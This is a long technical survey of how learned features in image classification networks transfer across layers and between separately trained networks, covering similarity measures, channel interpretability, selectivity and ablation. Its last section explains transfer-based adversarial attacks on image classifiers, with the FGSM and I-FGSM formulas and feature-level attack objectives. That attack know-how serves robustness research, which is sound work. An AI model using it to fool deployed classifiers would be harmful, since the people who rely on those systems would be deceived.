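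The best layer varied with the task and was often well before the end. DINOv2's performance at reading text in images peaked in the middle of the network and then dropped sharply. AIMv2 behaved similarly at detection and tracking. The middle layers of the Perception Encoder came close to AIMv2 on language tasks and to DINOv2 on spatial ones, but its final layer was "abysmal" at some tasks, such as locating an object from a description. Performance dropped less on tasks that resembled the training.

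In a smaller version of the encoder, the best layer for object detection was six layers before the last. Bolya and colleagues think the six layers after it act as a decoder, turning general features into the single summary of the image that caption matching requires. Improvements to the training raised the best layer's score by almost 10 points on the standard detection measure, while the last layer soon stopped improving. Two of the changes, gradually increasing the image size and summarising the patches differently, also moved the best layer deeper. Larger networks also had better middle layers for detection, but their last layers stagnated.

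The late decline thus doesn't require category labels. It can also occur after training on diverse data, since the Perception Encoder learned from billions of images. This seems to conflict with the ImageNet networks that showed no tunnel, but the choice of test tasks probably explains much of the disagreement. Harun and colleagues tested only whether networks could classify other pictures, which is close to what most of those networks had learned to do. Locating objects or judging depth requires information about position, and training an encoder to summarise whole images does little to preserve that information in the final layers.

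### A law, a tendency or a product of supervision

The claim that early layers are general has held up well. The result closest to an exception comes from a small network in the radar study. Freezing its first layer, which had been trained on military vehicles, lowered accuracy on ships from 87.6% to 86.1%, a difference of five images.

Features in late layers tend to transfer less well, but not always. The tendency is strongest after supervised training on a few categories, though Bolya and colleagues also found it with other kinds of training. Late layers keep the information that is useful for the training objective. How much performance drops on a new task depends on how far that task is from the objective and how strongly the loss compresses the features. A layer's number alone is a poor guide to how well its features transfer. In a 19-layer VGG trained on ten categories of tiny pictures,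 the useful features end at layer 7, while in several ImageNet transformers the last layer before the output is as good as any earlier layer for classifying new pictures.

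## Do separately trained networks learn the same features at the same depth?

A feature can be useful for a new task even if no other network has learned it. But an attack built on a substitute network has to disturb something the target network already relies on, because the target isn't retrained to suit the substitute. Frozen-layer experiments and linear probes can't identify features that the two networks share, because neither method compares what separately trained networks have learned.

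Two networks may also hold the same information in different forms. For example, one might have a channel for fur and a channel for brightness, while another has a channel for fur plus brightness and a channel for fur minus brightness. The second network has no fur channel, but a new layer could recover fur from either pair with a weighted sum, so both pairs are equally useful for any later task. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) describes networks that compute exactly the same function but arrange their activations differently, so an attack made directly on one network's activations does not necessarily harm the other.

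An attacker choosing a layer without seeing the target network would want to know whether layer 5 of one network has roughly the same function as layer 5 of another. But an attack that works by changing pixels doesn't require the two networks to have matching channels, or to represent a shared feature in the same layer.

### Scoring the similarity of two layers

The usual measure is centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for comparing networks. Show the same images to both networks and record the activations of one layer in each. Let X be the table for the first layer, with a row for each image and a column for each activation, and let Y be the table for the second. Subtract from every column its own average. Then

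linear CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries. Each entry of YᵀX shows how far one activation in the first layer rises and falls with one activation in the second. The denominator keeps the result between 0 and 1.

A score of 0 means that no activation in one layer is linearly related to any activation in the other. A score of 1 means that the two layers arrange the images in the same way, apart from a rotation or reflection and a change of overall scale, so images that are close together in one layer are also close together in the other. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) notes that high CKA shows similar geometry but doesn't establish that the layers are identical.

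Four images can cover every combination of furry or smooth and bright or dark, with each property scored +1 or −1. On these images, the CKA between a layer with separate fur and brightness channels and a layer whose two channels are the sum and difference of those scores is exactly 1, although the fur channel's correlation with either mixed channel is only 0.71. The CKA between a layer with only a fur channel and a layer with only a brightness channel is 0.

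CKA is designed to ignore rotations, but it is sensitive to stretching some directions more than others. Kornblith and colleagues prove that a measure that ignores every reversible linear transformation can't distinguish between layers with at least as many activations as images, provided the activations vary in as many independent directions as there are images. The third pooling output of VGG-16 has about 200,000 activations, four times the number of training images in CIFAR-10. CKA needs far fewer than 200,000 images. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), most versions of the score stabilized at 10,000 images.

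### Networks with different starting weights

Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, identical except for their random starting weights. For each layer of one copy, they looked for the most similar layer in another copy. When they measured similarity with linear CKA, this was the layer at the same position 99.3% of the time. The figure was 45.4% with linear regression, and 1.4% or 10.6% with canonical correlation analysis, an older measure that is unaffected by any reversible linear transformation, depending on how they summarised its results.

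So layers at the same depth correspond when the architecture and training data are the same. This test only finds the most similar layer, which may still not be very similar. The similarity scores rose towards 1 as the networks got wider, and early layers needed fewer channels than late ones to approach 1. Early layers were also similar between networks trained on CIFAR-10 and networks trained on CIFAR-100, while later layers were not. These results are similar to those of the frozen-layer experiments, but this comparison involved no retraining.

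Two networks shared only the directions in which their activations varied most, and these were far fewer than the channels. The layer before the output had about ten shared directions, the same as the number of categories in CIFAR-10. A perturbation may push the substitute's activations in a direction that has no counterpart in the target, even if the two layers have a high CKA.

Layer numbers no longer correspond when the architectures differ. When Kornblith and colleagues compared shallower and deeper networks, the deeper networks' extra layers seemed to fall between layers that matched those of the shallower ones. In a network with eight times the usual depth, more than half of the layers closely resembled the last one, and linear classifiers trained on each layer stopped improving less than halfway through the network. This looks much like the tunnel that Masarczyk and colleagues described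 four years later.

### Transformers against convolutional networks

In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) computed CKA between every layer of a vision transformer and every layer of a residual network. The lower half of the residual network resembled roughly the lowest quarter of the transformer, and its upper half resembled the next third of the transformer. The last third of the transformer was less similar to every layer of the residual network. They suggest this is probably because those layers mainly work on the class token, an extra slot where this kind of transformer gathers the information used for the final classification.

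A layer halfway up the transformer therefore corresponds to one well into the upper half of the residual network. If layer 6 of 12 is a good place to attack in one architecture, the middle of the other may not be.

The lowest layers differ too. A convolutional filter in an early layer covers only a small area of the image, whereas in a transformer's first layer some attention heads (the parts that combine information from different patches) use information from the whole image and others from nearby patches. Raghu and colleagues compared subsets of these heads with the early layers of the residual network. Similarity was highest for the most local heads and fell steadily as the heads used information from more distant patches.

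Training data also affected the lowest transformer layers. Large transformers trained on JFT-300M, a much bigger dataset than ImageNet, had local attention heads in their early layers, which combine information from nearby parts of the image. The same architectures trained only on ImageNet did not learn local attention in those layers, and they classified images much less accurately. Early layers converge on similar features more reliably when the architecture restricts them to small patches of the image.

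### Does each channel have a counterpart?

CKA compares whole layers, but an attack may depend on only a few channels. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four networks based on AlexNet on ImageNet from different starting weights. Their accuracies ranged from 58.65% to 58.84%. The researchers then matched each channel in one network with the channel in the same layer of another network that had the most correlated activations, measured over all validation images and all positions in the feature map.

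| Convolutional layer | Channels | Channels with no counterpart correlated above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17% |
| 2 | 256 | 37% |
| 3 | 384 | 63% |
| 4 | 384 | 92% |
| 5 | 256 | 75% |

Some channels in every layer had a near-perfect match in the other network, but by layer 4 most had no close match. Agreement recovered a little at layer 5. Li and colleagues suggest that this pattern is linked to the dip at the middle layers in the 2014 experiment.

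A channel without a partner may still represent something that the other network spreads over several channels. If the other network spread fur evenly over four channels, each mixing it with three unrelated properties of equal strength, the fur channel would correlate at only 0.5 with each of them and fail the test. Li and colleagues checked for this by training a linear mapping that predicts each channel of one network from a weighted sum of the other network's channels, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. Each prediction needed an average of 4.7 channels in layer 1 and 2.5 in layer 2. Small groups of channels in these layers therefore represent much the same information in both networks, even where single channels don't match.

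For layers 3 to 5, the predictions were poor even without the penalty. Li and colleagues say they don't fully understand why. The networks may have learned different features there, or training may have failed to find a good mapping. The researchers also looked for matches only within the same layer, so a feature that one network computes in layer 3 and the other in layer 4 would count as unmatched.

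*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) removes that restriction. Dravid and colleagues compared channels from all layers of several networks that generate images and five that analyse them, which were trained with labels, with captions or with neither. They rescaled the feature maps to a common size, correlated them over 1,600 generated images, and kept a pair of channels only if each was among the other's five best matches. They typically found about 50 shared concepts, though the networks had thousands of channels. For photographs of tench, a freshwater fish, these concepts included the fish, the angler's head, hand and shirt, and contours and shading.

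Fifty is a small number, though the procedure probably undercounts. It finds every match through the generator, so it misses any feature that all the classifiers share but the generator lacks. But it selects matches by rank, without requiring a minimum correlation, so some of the pairs may be only loosely similar. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) presents matched units of this kind for larger models, pairing an image generator with an image-and-caption network at four sizes.

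Researchers have more recently looked for shared features that no single channel represents. A sparse autoencoder is an add-on network that rewrites a layer's activations as a few active entries from a large dictionary of learned "concepts". Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one dictionary of 6,144 concepts for three transformers at once: DINOv2, SigLIP (trained on captioned images) and a ViT (trained on ImageNet categories). At each training step, the autoencoder converted one network's activations into a list of concepts, then used that list to reconstruct the activations of all three.

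More than 1,000 of the concepts were active about equally often in all three networks. This could happen even if the networks responded to different things, so Thasarathan and colleagues also counted how often a concept was active in all three on the same patch. For the roughly 100 concepts that contributed most to the reconstruction, this happened 50% to 80% of the time. DINOv2 shared the least and had its own concepts for perspective and depth.

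Concepts that were often active together also tended to contribute more to the reconstruction (correlation 0.63, and 0.89 among those that coincided at least 1,000 times). Part of this correlation is expected, because a concept that is active on more patches will tend to score higher on both measures. The joint training also rewards concepts that suit all three networks. When Thasarathan and colleagues trained a separate dictionary for each network, only 38% of the shared concepts had a close counterpart in ViT's dictionary, 26% in DINOv2's and 23% in SigLIP's. They conclude that joint training finds concepts that separate training misses, but it may also produce a shared set of concepts that no network uses by itself.

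They used only the final layers. Their result shows that some agreement remains at the top of large networks, but the result can't be compared with Li and colleagues' percentages to determine how agreement changes with depth.

### How far CKA can be trusted

CKA gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most, and a few unusual images can dominate those directions. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Copy a layer's activations for n images and move one image's activations further and further away in any direction. The CKA between the original and the copy approaches

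(1/n) × (squared length of that image's original activations / average squared length) × √D

where D is the effective number of directions in which the activations vary. For an average image among 10,000 in a layer with D = 100, the limit is about 0.001, although 9,999 of the images haven't moved. The distance has to be large for a single image, but moving a whole category takes much less. Davari and colleagues shifted part of the activations in a CIFAR-10 network in a direction that left the categories just as easy to separate. CKA quickly dropped to nearly 0, while one linear classifier still sorted both versions with over 90% accuracy.

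They then trained working networks further to keep their outputs the same while producing a chosen pattern of CKA scores between layers. A network with 85.9% accuracy still had 85.4% whether they made its first and last layers look alike or made all its layers look different. They also made the grid of scores resemble a Christmas tree or a carrot. After one of these manipulations, the representations of a group of images from a single category had moved far away from the rest. Such a shift doesn't affect the next layer if that layer gives no weight to the direction of the shift.

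High similarity scores can also mislead. Davari and colleagues compared a network trained normally on CIFAR-10 with one trained on random labels and with an untrained one. The early layers scored relatively high in both comparisons, even though their filters looked drastically different and linear probes showed that the layers were not equally useful. Kornblith and colleagues had reported much lower similarity between trained and untrained networks. The disagreement may partly reflect the images, because two photographs with similar pixels will produce similar activations in almost any shallow layer, trained or not.

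CKA scores can mislead anyone who uses them to judge whether an attack will transfer, as *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) does for convolutional networks. A low score doesn't show that the target is safe, because its owner could lower the score without changing what the network does. Nor does a high score show that the attack will transfer, because the score describes how two layers respond to ordinary photographs, while the attack depends on how they respond to small, deliberately chosen changes.

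Davari and colleagues don't reject CKA. They note that many applications may never involve the transformations that make it unreliable, and advise particular caution when nobody knows how a network was trained. Their objection does little to weaken the layer-matching result, since Kornblith and colleagues trained all ten networks in the same way and an unreliable score would be unlikely to identify the right layer 99.3% of the time. Li and colleagues also found, without using CKA, that early layers agree. They correlated single channels and got similar matches with a second measure of statistical dependence. The alignment between transformers and residual networks is less certain because it depends on CKA scores between very different architectures, with no known correct answer to check them against.

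## Why does a single feature map favour particular object categories?

Similarity scores and frozen-layer tests mostly describe whole layers. Within a layer, many channels respond much more strongly to some categories than to others. Researchers disagree about where this preference comes from and whether networks need it.

### Measuring the preference

The class selectivity index of Morcos and colleagues is calculated by subtracting a channel's average activation on all other categories from its average on the category that activates it most, then dividing by the sum of the two averages. A channel that averages 0.9 on photographs of dogs and 0.3 on everything else scores (0.9 − 0.3) / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.5. The index depends only on the ratio of the two averages, so a score of 0.5 always means that the channel's average activation is three times as high on its top category as on the others.

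Typical scores are lower. Leavitt and Morcos measured a mean of 0.35, or about twice the activation for the favourite category, in an 18-layer residual network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. They measured a mean of 0.22 in a 20-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10. Morcos and colleagues found that selectivity rises with depth on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

The index can be high even when a channel responds equally strongly to two categories. If a channel averages 0.9 for digital clocks, 0.9 for cauliflowers and 0 for ImageNet's other 998 categories, its mean over all categories except digital clocks is only 0.0009, and it scores 0.998. The index also ignores where in the image the channel is active.

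### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, compared feature maps with labelled regions of images. They merged several datasets into one collection, Broden, in which most images have a label for every pixel. It covers 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures, colours and whole scenes. For each channel, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the channel's feature maps.
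2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of the channel's activations exceed, counting all images and all positions.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the image and mark the region above the threshold.
4. For each concept, divide the area where the marked and labelled regions overlap by the area that either of them covers, with both areas added up over the images. This ratio is called intersection over union, or IoU.
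5. If the best concept has an IoU above 0.04, count the channel as a detector for it.

Suppose one channel's marked regions total 1,000 pixels, the labelled horses total 3,000, and the overlap is 500. The IoU is 500 / 3,500, or 0.14, and the channel counts as a horse detector.

An IoU threshold of 0.04 is lenient, since marked and labelled regions of equal size need to share only about 8% of their area. But a channel that marks 0.5% of all positions can't cover much of a large object, so even good detectors get low scores. Bau and colleagues report that changing the threshold alters the number of detectors in each network but not the ranking of the networks.

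*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), the longer version of the paper, sorts the channels of an AlexNet trained on 205 kinds of scene by what human raters saw in them. The table leaves out materials and scenes.

| Convolutional layer | Channels with an agreed description | Colour or texture | Part | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 55 | 0 | 2 |
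| 2 | 126 of 256 | 98 | 0 | 22 |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 108 | 13 | 109 |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 91 | 17 | 127 |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 35 | 16 | 114 |

Raters accepted the automatic label for only 37% of the described channels in layer 1 but for 71% in layer 5. They accepted labels written by other people for 82% in layer 1 and 91% in layer 5. The automatic method is therefore most reliable in the upper layers, where the object detectors are.

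*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) found a similar progression in a VGG-16 trained on 365 kinds of scene. Channels in the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object and 22 kinds of part, compared with 28 and 25 two layers earlier. These counts aren't comparable with AlexNet's, because the 2020 study used a 1% threshold and took its regions from a segmentation network instead of human labels.

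A channel's label also depends on the activation threshold. Zhou and colleagues (2017) show one channel that detects paintings and another that detects horses when only the top 0.5% of activations count. At looser thresholds, the best match for both is the colour brown. "Horse detector" therefore describes a channel's strongest responses, and its weaker ones may be to something simpler, such as a colour. The method also misses concepts that Broden lacks, such as the corner of a room, and concepts that several channels represent jointly.

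Some category preference is a by-product of detecting a concept. For example, a channel that responds to beds will favour bedrooms and youth hostels over car parks.

### Rotating the channels

Bau and colleagues (2017) tested whether any mixture of channels would match a concept as well as a single channel does, by rotating a layer's activations. At each position of the image, layer 5 of AlexNet produces 256 numbers, one per channel. A rotation replaces them with 256 weighted sums of the same numbers. This loses no information, because the opposite rotation recovers the originals.

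A random rotation reduced the layer's number of unique detectors (distinct concepts matched by at least one channel) by 80%. Smaller rotations reduced it less. When the network also includes the opposite rotation, it classifies every image exactly as before, so the loss of interpretable channels does not reduce accuracy.

Zhou and colleagues (2017) also checked that a network could learn from rotated features. They froze an AlexNet up to its last pooling layer and retrained the fully connected layers from random weights. Accuracy at classifying scenes into 365 categories was 51.9% with the original features and 51.7% with the rotated ones, compared with 50.3% before retraining.

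This shows that a layer's usefulness for classification doesn't depend on individual channels matching concepts. Training still produces many channels that match concepts, so something about training must favour them.

### The training data and its labels

Training data has an effect. When Bau and colleagues (2017) trained the same architectures on scenes and on ImageNet's objects, the networks trained on scenes had more unique detectors. They suggest this is because a scene consists of many objects, so detecting those objects helps a network recognise the scene.

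Zhou and colleagues (2017) trained an AlexNet on ImageNet, then fine-tuned it on scenes and tracked how individual channels changed. In layer 5, 117 of the 256 channels switched to a different concept. One channel went from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls, and two other dog channels switched to horses and cows, which are common in scene categories such as pasture and corral. When they fine-tuned a scene network on ImageNet instead, several channels became dog detectors. They attribute this to ImageNet's mix of categories, many of which are dog breeds.

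Most of the 117 channels that changed kept some visual similarity to their old concept. The new concept had a similar shape in 47 channels, a similar texture in 31 and a similar colour in 18, and it was a similar type of object in 13. Only 8 showed no clear connection. Fine-tuning apparently tends to adapt an existing detector to the nearest useful concept.

These experiments show that changing the dataset changes what channels respond to. The labels and photographs changed together, so their effects can't be separated. The dog detectors make it reasonable to infer that class frequencies also influence what channels respond to, but no one has tested this by varying only the number of images per category.

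A feature map can detect a category that was never labelled in training. Channel 150 in the VGG-16 of Bau and colleagues (2020) detects aeroplanes, although the training labels named only scenes, such as airfields and hangars. A simple threshold on this channel separated ImageNet's two aeroplane categories from its other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. An object detector can therefore be useful on a new dataset if the pictures contain that object. The study also found channels for ovens and chairs in a network that generates kitchen pictures and was trained without category labels.

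### The objective and the classifier

The training objective also has an effect. Zhou and colleagues (2017) found that networks trained on tasks that need no human labels, such as solving jigsaw puzzles made from images or predicting sounds from video frames, had many texture detectors but few object detectors. A network trained to colour grey images had almost no colour detectors, as expected given that its input contains no colour. A network trained to write captions had many object detectors. Zhou and colleagues conclude that channels tend to represent whatever the task requires.

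Those tasks often came with their own images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the objective. Leavitt and Morcos did isolate it by adding one term to the loss and leaving the architecture and images alone. Writing L for the usual classification loss and S for mean selectivity over the channels of the convolutional layers, they trained networks to minimise

L − α × S

Selectivity fell when a negative α penalised it and rose when a positive α rewarded it. This shows that the objective can control category preference, but it doesn't explain why the ordinary loss (α = 0) produces as much selectivity as it does.

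One explanation is the signal that each channel gets from the classifier. In a residual network, the classifier averages each feature map and computes a category's score as a weighted sum of the averages. With the standard loss, the derivative of the loss with respect to channel n's average is

sum over categories c of (p_c − y_c) × w_cn

where p_c is the predicted probability of category c, y_c is 1 for the correct category and 0 for the others, and w_cn is the weight that connects channel n to category c. Training changes the layers below so as to move each activation against its derivative.

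In a network with only two categories, a channel might have a weight of 2 for dogs and −1 for cars. If the network gives a dog photograph a 60% probability of being a dog, the derivative is (0.6 − 1) × 2 + 0.4 × (−1) = −1.2, and training makes the channel more active on that photograph. If it gives a car photograph a 60% probability of being a car, the derivative is 0.4 × 2 + (0.6 − 1) × (−1) = 1.2, and training makes the channel less active on that photograph. Training would therefore strengthen a small accidental preference for dogs.

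The rotation experiment shows why this explanation is incomplete. A classifier can work equally well on rotated channels if its weights are rotated in the same way, and the same derivative would then reinforce category preferences in the mixed channels. Weighted sums therefore explain why a layer as a whole comes to separate the categories, but not why single channels do.

Some other part of the network must treat channels individually. ReLU is an obvious candidate, because it sets negative values to zero in each channel separately, so rotating the channels before ReLU would change the result. This is an inference, since none of these studies tested whether the preference disappears without ReLU.

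There is better evidence that other per-channel operations matter. Batch normalisation rescales each channel's activations during training to a standard average and spread. Bau and colleagues (2017) found that adding it to AlexNet sharply reduced the number of detectors, while accuracy went from 50.0% to 50.5%. Morcos and colleagues found that it lowered class selectivity on CIFAR-10 but increased mutual information, a measure that also counts information about several categories. Bau and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation makes it easy for a network to rotate its channels during training, but this explanation hasn't been demonstrated.

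### One channel for several concepts

A channel can also favour two unrelated categories. Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that channel 1660 in the layer before the output of a ResNet-50 responds to both digital clocks and cauliflowers. They call a channel "polysemantic" if it responds to several unrelated concepts.

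Many channels contribute to more than one category because the categories share a feature. A fur channel, for example, is relevant to every breed of dog. To distinguish these channels from ones that mix unrelated concepts, Hesse and colleagues calculated, for each category, how much every channel in the previous layer contributed to the channel in question. They then computed the cosine similarity of the two categories' lists of contributions, which is 1 if the lists are proportional and 0 if they have nothing in common. They call a channel polysemantic if the similarity is below 0.5. Channel 1660 scored 0.47, just under the threshold.

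They then split such channels in two without changing the network's output. One new channel keeps the connections that matter for clocks and drops those that matter mainly for cauliflowers, and the other does the reverse. Connections that belong to neither concept would now count twice, so a third channel subtracts them once. Across all the split channels, the channel for the first concept had 114% of the original activation on images of that concept and −9% on images of the other. For the second concept's channel, the figures were 125% and −21%. The third channel's activation was close to zero.

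The clean split is good evidence that mixed channels exist and that different inputs drive their different responses. The reason they exist is less certain. A common hypothesis is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has channels, so some channels represent several. Sharing a channel should do little harm when the concepts rarely appear together, as with a beak and a car mirror. Hesse and colleagues mention superposition as a possible cause but don't test it. The layer they studied has 2,048 channels for 1,000 categories, so any shortage of channels would have to come from concepts finer than the categories.

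An earlier experiment fits the hypothesis. Bau and colleagues (2017) tripled the channels in AlexNet's layer 5 from 256 to 768 and found many more unique detectors at about the same accuracy. Increasing the number to 1,024 or 2,048 didn't add many more. Perhaps 256 channels were too few for the concepts the network could use, but Bau and colleagues didn't check whether mixed channels became rarer. Wider layers also have more chances to match a concept anyway. *DUNE* (2026) aims to separate mixed channels without losing predictive performance.

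### Removing channels from a trained network

A channel may favour a category without the network relying on that channel. The usual test for this reliance is ablation, which sets the channel's activations to zero and measures how much worse the network performs.

Morcos and colleagues ablated channels in networks trained on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Selective channels were no more important than others. The rank correlation between selectivity and the damage from ablation was 0.095 on the digits and −0.428 on CIFAR-10, where removing more selective channels tended to do less harm. Most of this negative correlation came from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. The researchers suggested that highly selective channels might even be harmful.

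Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the test but measured accuracy for each category separately. In an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene, they removed a layer-5 channel that responds to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a waterfall channel lowered accuracy on the waterfall category by 50 points.

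The overall figure moves so little because it is an average. With equal numbers of test images in 365 categories, a loss of 23 points in one category lowers the average by 23 / 365, or 0.06 points. Slight gains in other categories can offset some of this drop.

When Zhou and colleagues (2018) removed layer-5 channels one at a time, more than half of the removals lowered accuracy on at least one category by over 10 points, although none lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point. Some of the drop in the worst-affected category is due to chance, because it is the largest of 365 results. But chance doesn't explain the whole effect, because the worst-affected category lost less accuracy when they removed random mixtures of channels instead.

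Their results also explain the apparent conflict with Morcos and colleagues. Removing more selective channels caused smaller losses in overall accuracy but larger losses in the category that suffered most. Selectivity gave some indication of which category that would be, as a simple classifier given each channel's selectivity for every category picked the right one 38% of the time in networks it hadn't been fitted to. Leavitt and Morcos point out that the category harmed isn't always the one the channel favours.

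Bau and colleagues (2020) removed groups of channels from the last convolutional layer of their VGG-16. They measured how well the network could tell ski resorts from all other scenes, where guessing scores 50%.

| Channels removed | Telling ski resorts from other scenes | Accuracy over all 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
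| The 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four most important channels detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. Results were similar across all 365 categories. Removing a category's 20 most important channels reduced its accuracy to 53.0% on average. The channels that matched a concept best tended to be important for many categories, while those important for one or none were harder to interpret. In direct attacks on the same network, the channels most important to the original and false categories changed most.

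Ablation can miss an essential function if several channels perform it, because removing one of them may have no effect. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports some units that matter for most categories, some that matter for only a few, and some that appear not to matter at all, but a unit in the last group could have a duplicate. Removing a channel also damages a network that was trained with it, so ablation can't show whether a network trained without such channels would have done equally well.

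### Training networks to be less selective

Leavitt and Morcos used their modified loss to train networks with different penalties on selectivity, then compared their accuracy with that of networks trained normally.

| Network and images | Change in mean selectivity | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 18-layer residual network, Tiny ImageNet | From 0.35 to 0.22 | From 51.57% to 53.60% |
| Same | From 0.35 to 0.12 | No significant change |
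| 20-layer residual network, CIFAR-10 | Divided by about 2.5 | None |
| Same | Divided by about 20 | Down about 2% |
| Network similar to VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Divided by 10 | Down about 1% |

Rewarding selectivity significantly lowered accuracy on Tiny ImageNet even at the smallest reward tested, and the largest reward brought accuracy down to about 25%.

Training could reduce the penalty by rotating the representation, which would spread each category preference over several channels so that no single channel shows it. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the weighted sum of channels with the highest selectivity. This maximum also fell as the penalty increased, so the preferences had not merely been spread across channels. The exception was the last two convolutional layers, where the maximum hardly changed. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that these layers are too close to the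 output for the penalty to have much effect, which makes sense because classification depends on features that separate the categories.

The ablation and training results are compatible, because a normally trained network can rely on its bed channel to recognise youth hostels while another network learns to recognise them without such selective channels. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) concludes that class selectivity in single neurons may be a "red herring" for understanding how networks work. That seems too strong for anyone studying one particular trained network, as an attacker does with a substitute model, because removing the right 20 channels can nearly destroy its ability to recognise a category.

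Selectivity may matter more at some stages of training than at others. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) finds that it is important for learning in the first epochs (passes through the training data). But Leavitt and Morcos applied their penalty from the start in nearly all their runs, so early selectivity can't be essential in every network. The 2023 paper also describes their follow-up work, in which rewarding selectivity made networks more robust to adversarial attacks and penalising it made them more robust to naturalistic changes in the images.

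## How does an attack on an intermediate layer work?

An attacker with a substitute model can measure how a change in the pixels affects the model's output or one of its layers. An output attack raises the classification loss, which lowers the probability the substitute assigns to the correct category. A feature-level attack changes the activations of an intermediate layer and relies on later layers to turn that change into a wrong answer. Both attacks alter only the pixels and produce an ordinary image within the perturbation budget.

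### Why output attacks overfit the substitute

The simplest output attack is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇J)

Here x is the original image, x′ is the altered one and J is the classification loss. ∇J lists the derivative of J with respect to every pixel value, and sign keeps only whether each derivative is positive or negative. With a budget of 16, each value goes up or down by 16, whichever increases the loss. The iterative version, I-FGSM, takes many smaller steps, recalculates the derivatives after each one and clips the total change to each value to the budget.

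In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran both attacks on 1,000 images, with a ResNet-50 as the substitute and a budget of 16. The table shows the percentage of altered images that each network misclassified.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (substitute) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step (FGSM) | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 |
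| Ten steps (I-FGSM) | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 |
| Ten steps, averaged derivatives (EMI-FGSM) | 100.0 | 84.7 | 64.3 | 25.2 |

Ten steps of I-FGSM fool the substitute almost every time, but they fool every other network less often than a single step does. The extra steps overfit by exploiting details of the substitute that the other networks don't share. The attack in the last row averages the derivatives over several nearby images and adds part of each step to the next. Like I-FGSM, it attacks the output, but it overfits less, so output attacks don't have to overfit as badly as I-FGSM does.

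Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation based on derivatives in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay*. The derivative of the loss with respect to a category's score is p − y, the predicted probability minus the label, as in training. Suppose that after a few steps on a dog photograph, the substitute gives dog 1%, cat 98% and fox 1%. Its derivatives are −0.99, 0.98 and 0.01, so the next step makes the image more cat-like and barely pushes it towards fox. If the target gives dog 70%, cat 10% and fox 20%, its derivatives are −0.30, 0.10 and 0.20, so a push towards fox would raise its loss more than a push towards cat.

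Li and colleagues compared the pixel derivatives of ten pairs of VGG-19 networks during an I-FGSM attack and found that, after some initial steps, they grew less and less alike. Replacing the substitute's values of p − y with the target's improved transfer considerably, especially in the early steps. Copying the target's pattern of active and inactive ReLUs also improved transfer, and mattered slightly more towards the end. Both changes require access to the target, which an attacker may not have, but the experiment shows where the two networks' derivatives diverge.

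### Three ways to change the features

A feature-level attack first records the activations F(x) that the original image produces at the attacked layer. It then defines a loss on the activations F(x′) of the altered image, calculates the derivatives of that loss with respect to the pixels, and changes the pixels in small clipped steps, as I-FGSM does. If the loss uses only these activations, the calculation doesn't involve the layers above, so their weights can't bias the attack towards the substitute's own categories.

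The most direct objective is to move the activations as far as possible from their original values. Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2018), in *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, combined this with an output attack. They maximised

J + λ × sum over layers of ‖T(F(x′)) − T(F(x))‖ + η × S

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a list of numbers, and λ and η set the weight of each term. They rescaled every layer's activations to run from 0 to 1, and T then takes the square root of each. An activation of 0.81 becomes 0.9 and one of 0.01 becomes 0.1, so the largest activations dominate the distance less.

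S rewards smooth perturbations. It averages the perturbation over every 3-by-3 group of pixels and adds up the absolute values of the averages. A uniform change of 16 gives averages of 16, while a checkerboard of +16 and −16 gives averages with an absolute value of about 1.8. Zhou and colleagues argue that convolutional filters would average out the checkerboard in much the same way, so it would have little effect on the prediction.

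With Inception-v3 as the substitute and a budget of 16, the feature attack cut the accuracy of Inception-v4 to 22.1%, compared with 67.7% for the iterative output attack. The smoothness term alone did slightly worse than the output attack on this target, so the gain depended on the feature distance. With VGG-16 as the substitute, however, the output attack was stronger, cutting Inception-v4's accuracy to 24.5%, compared with 28.1% for the feature attack.

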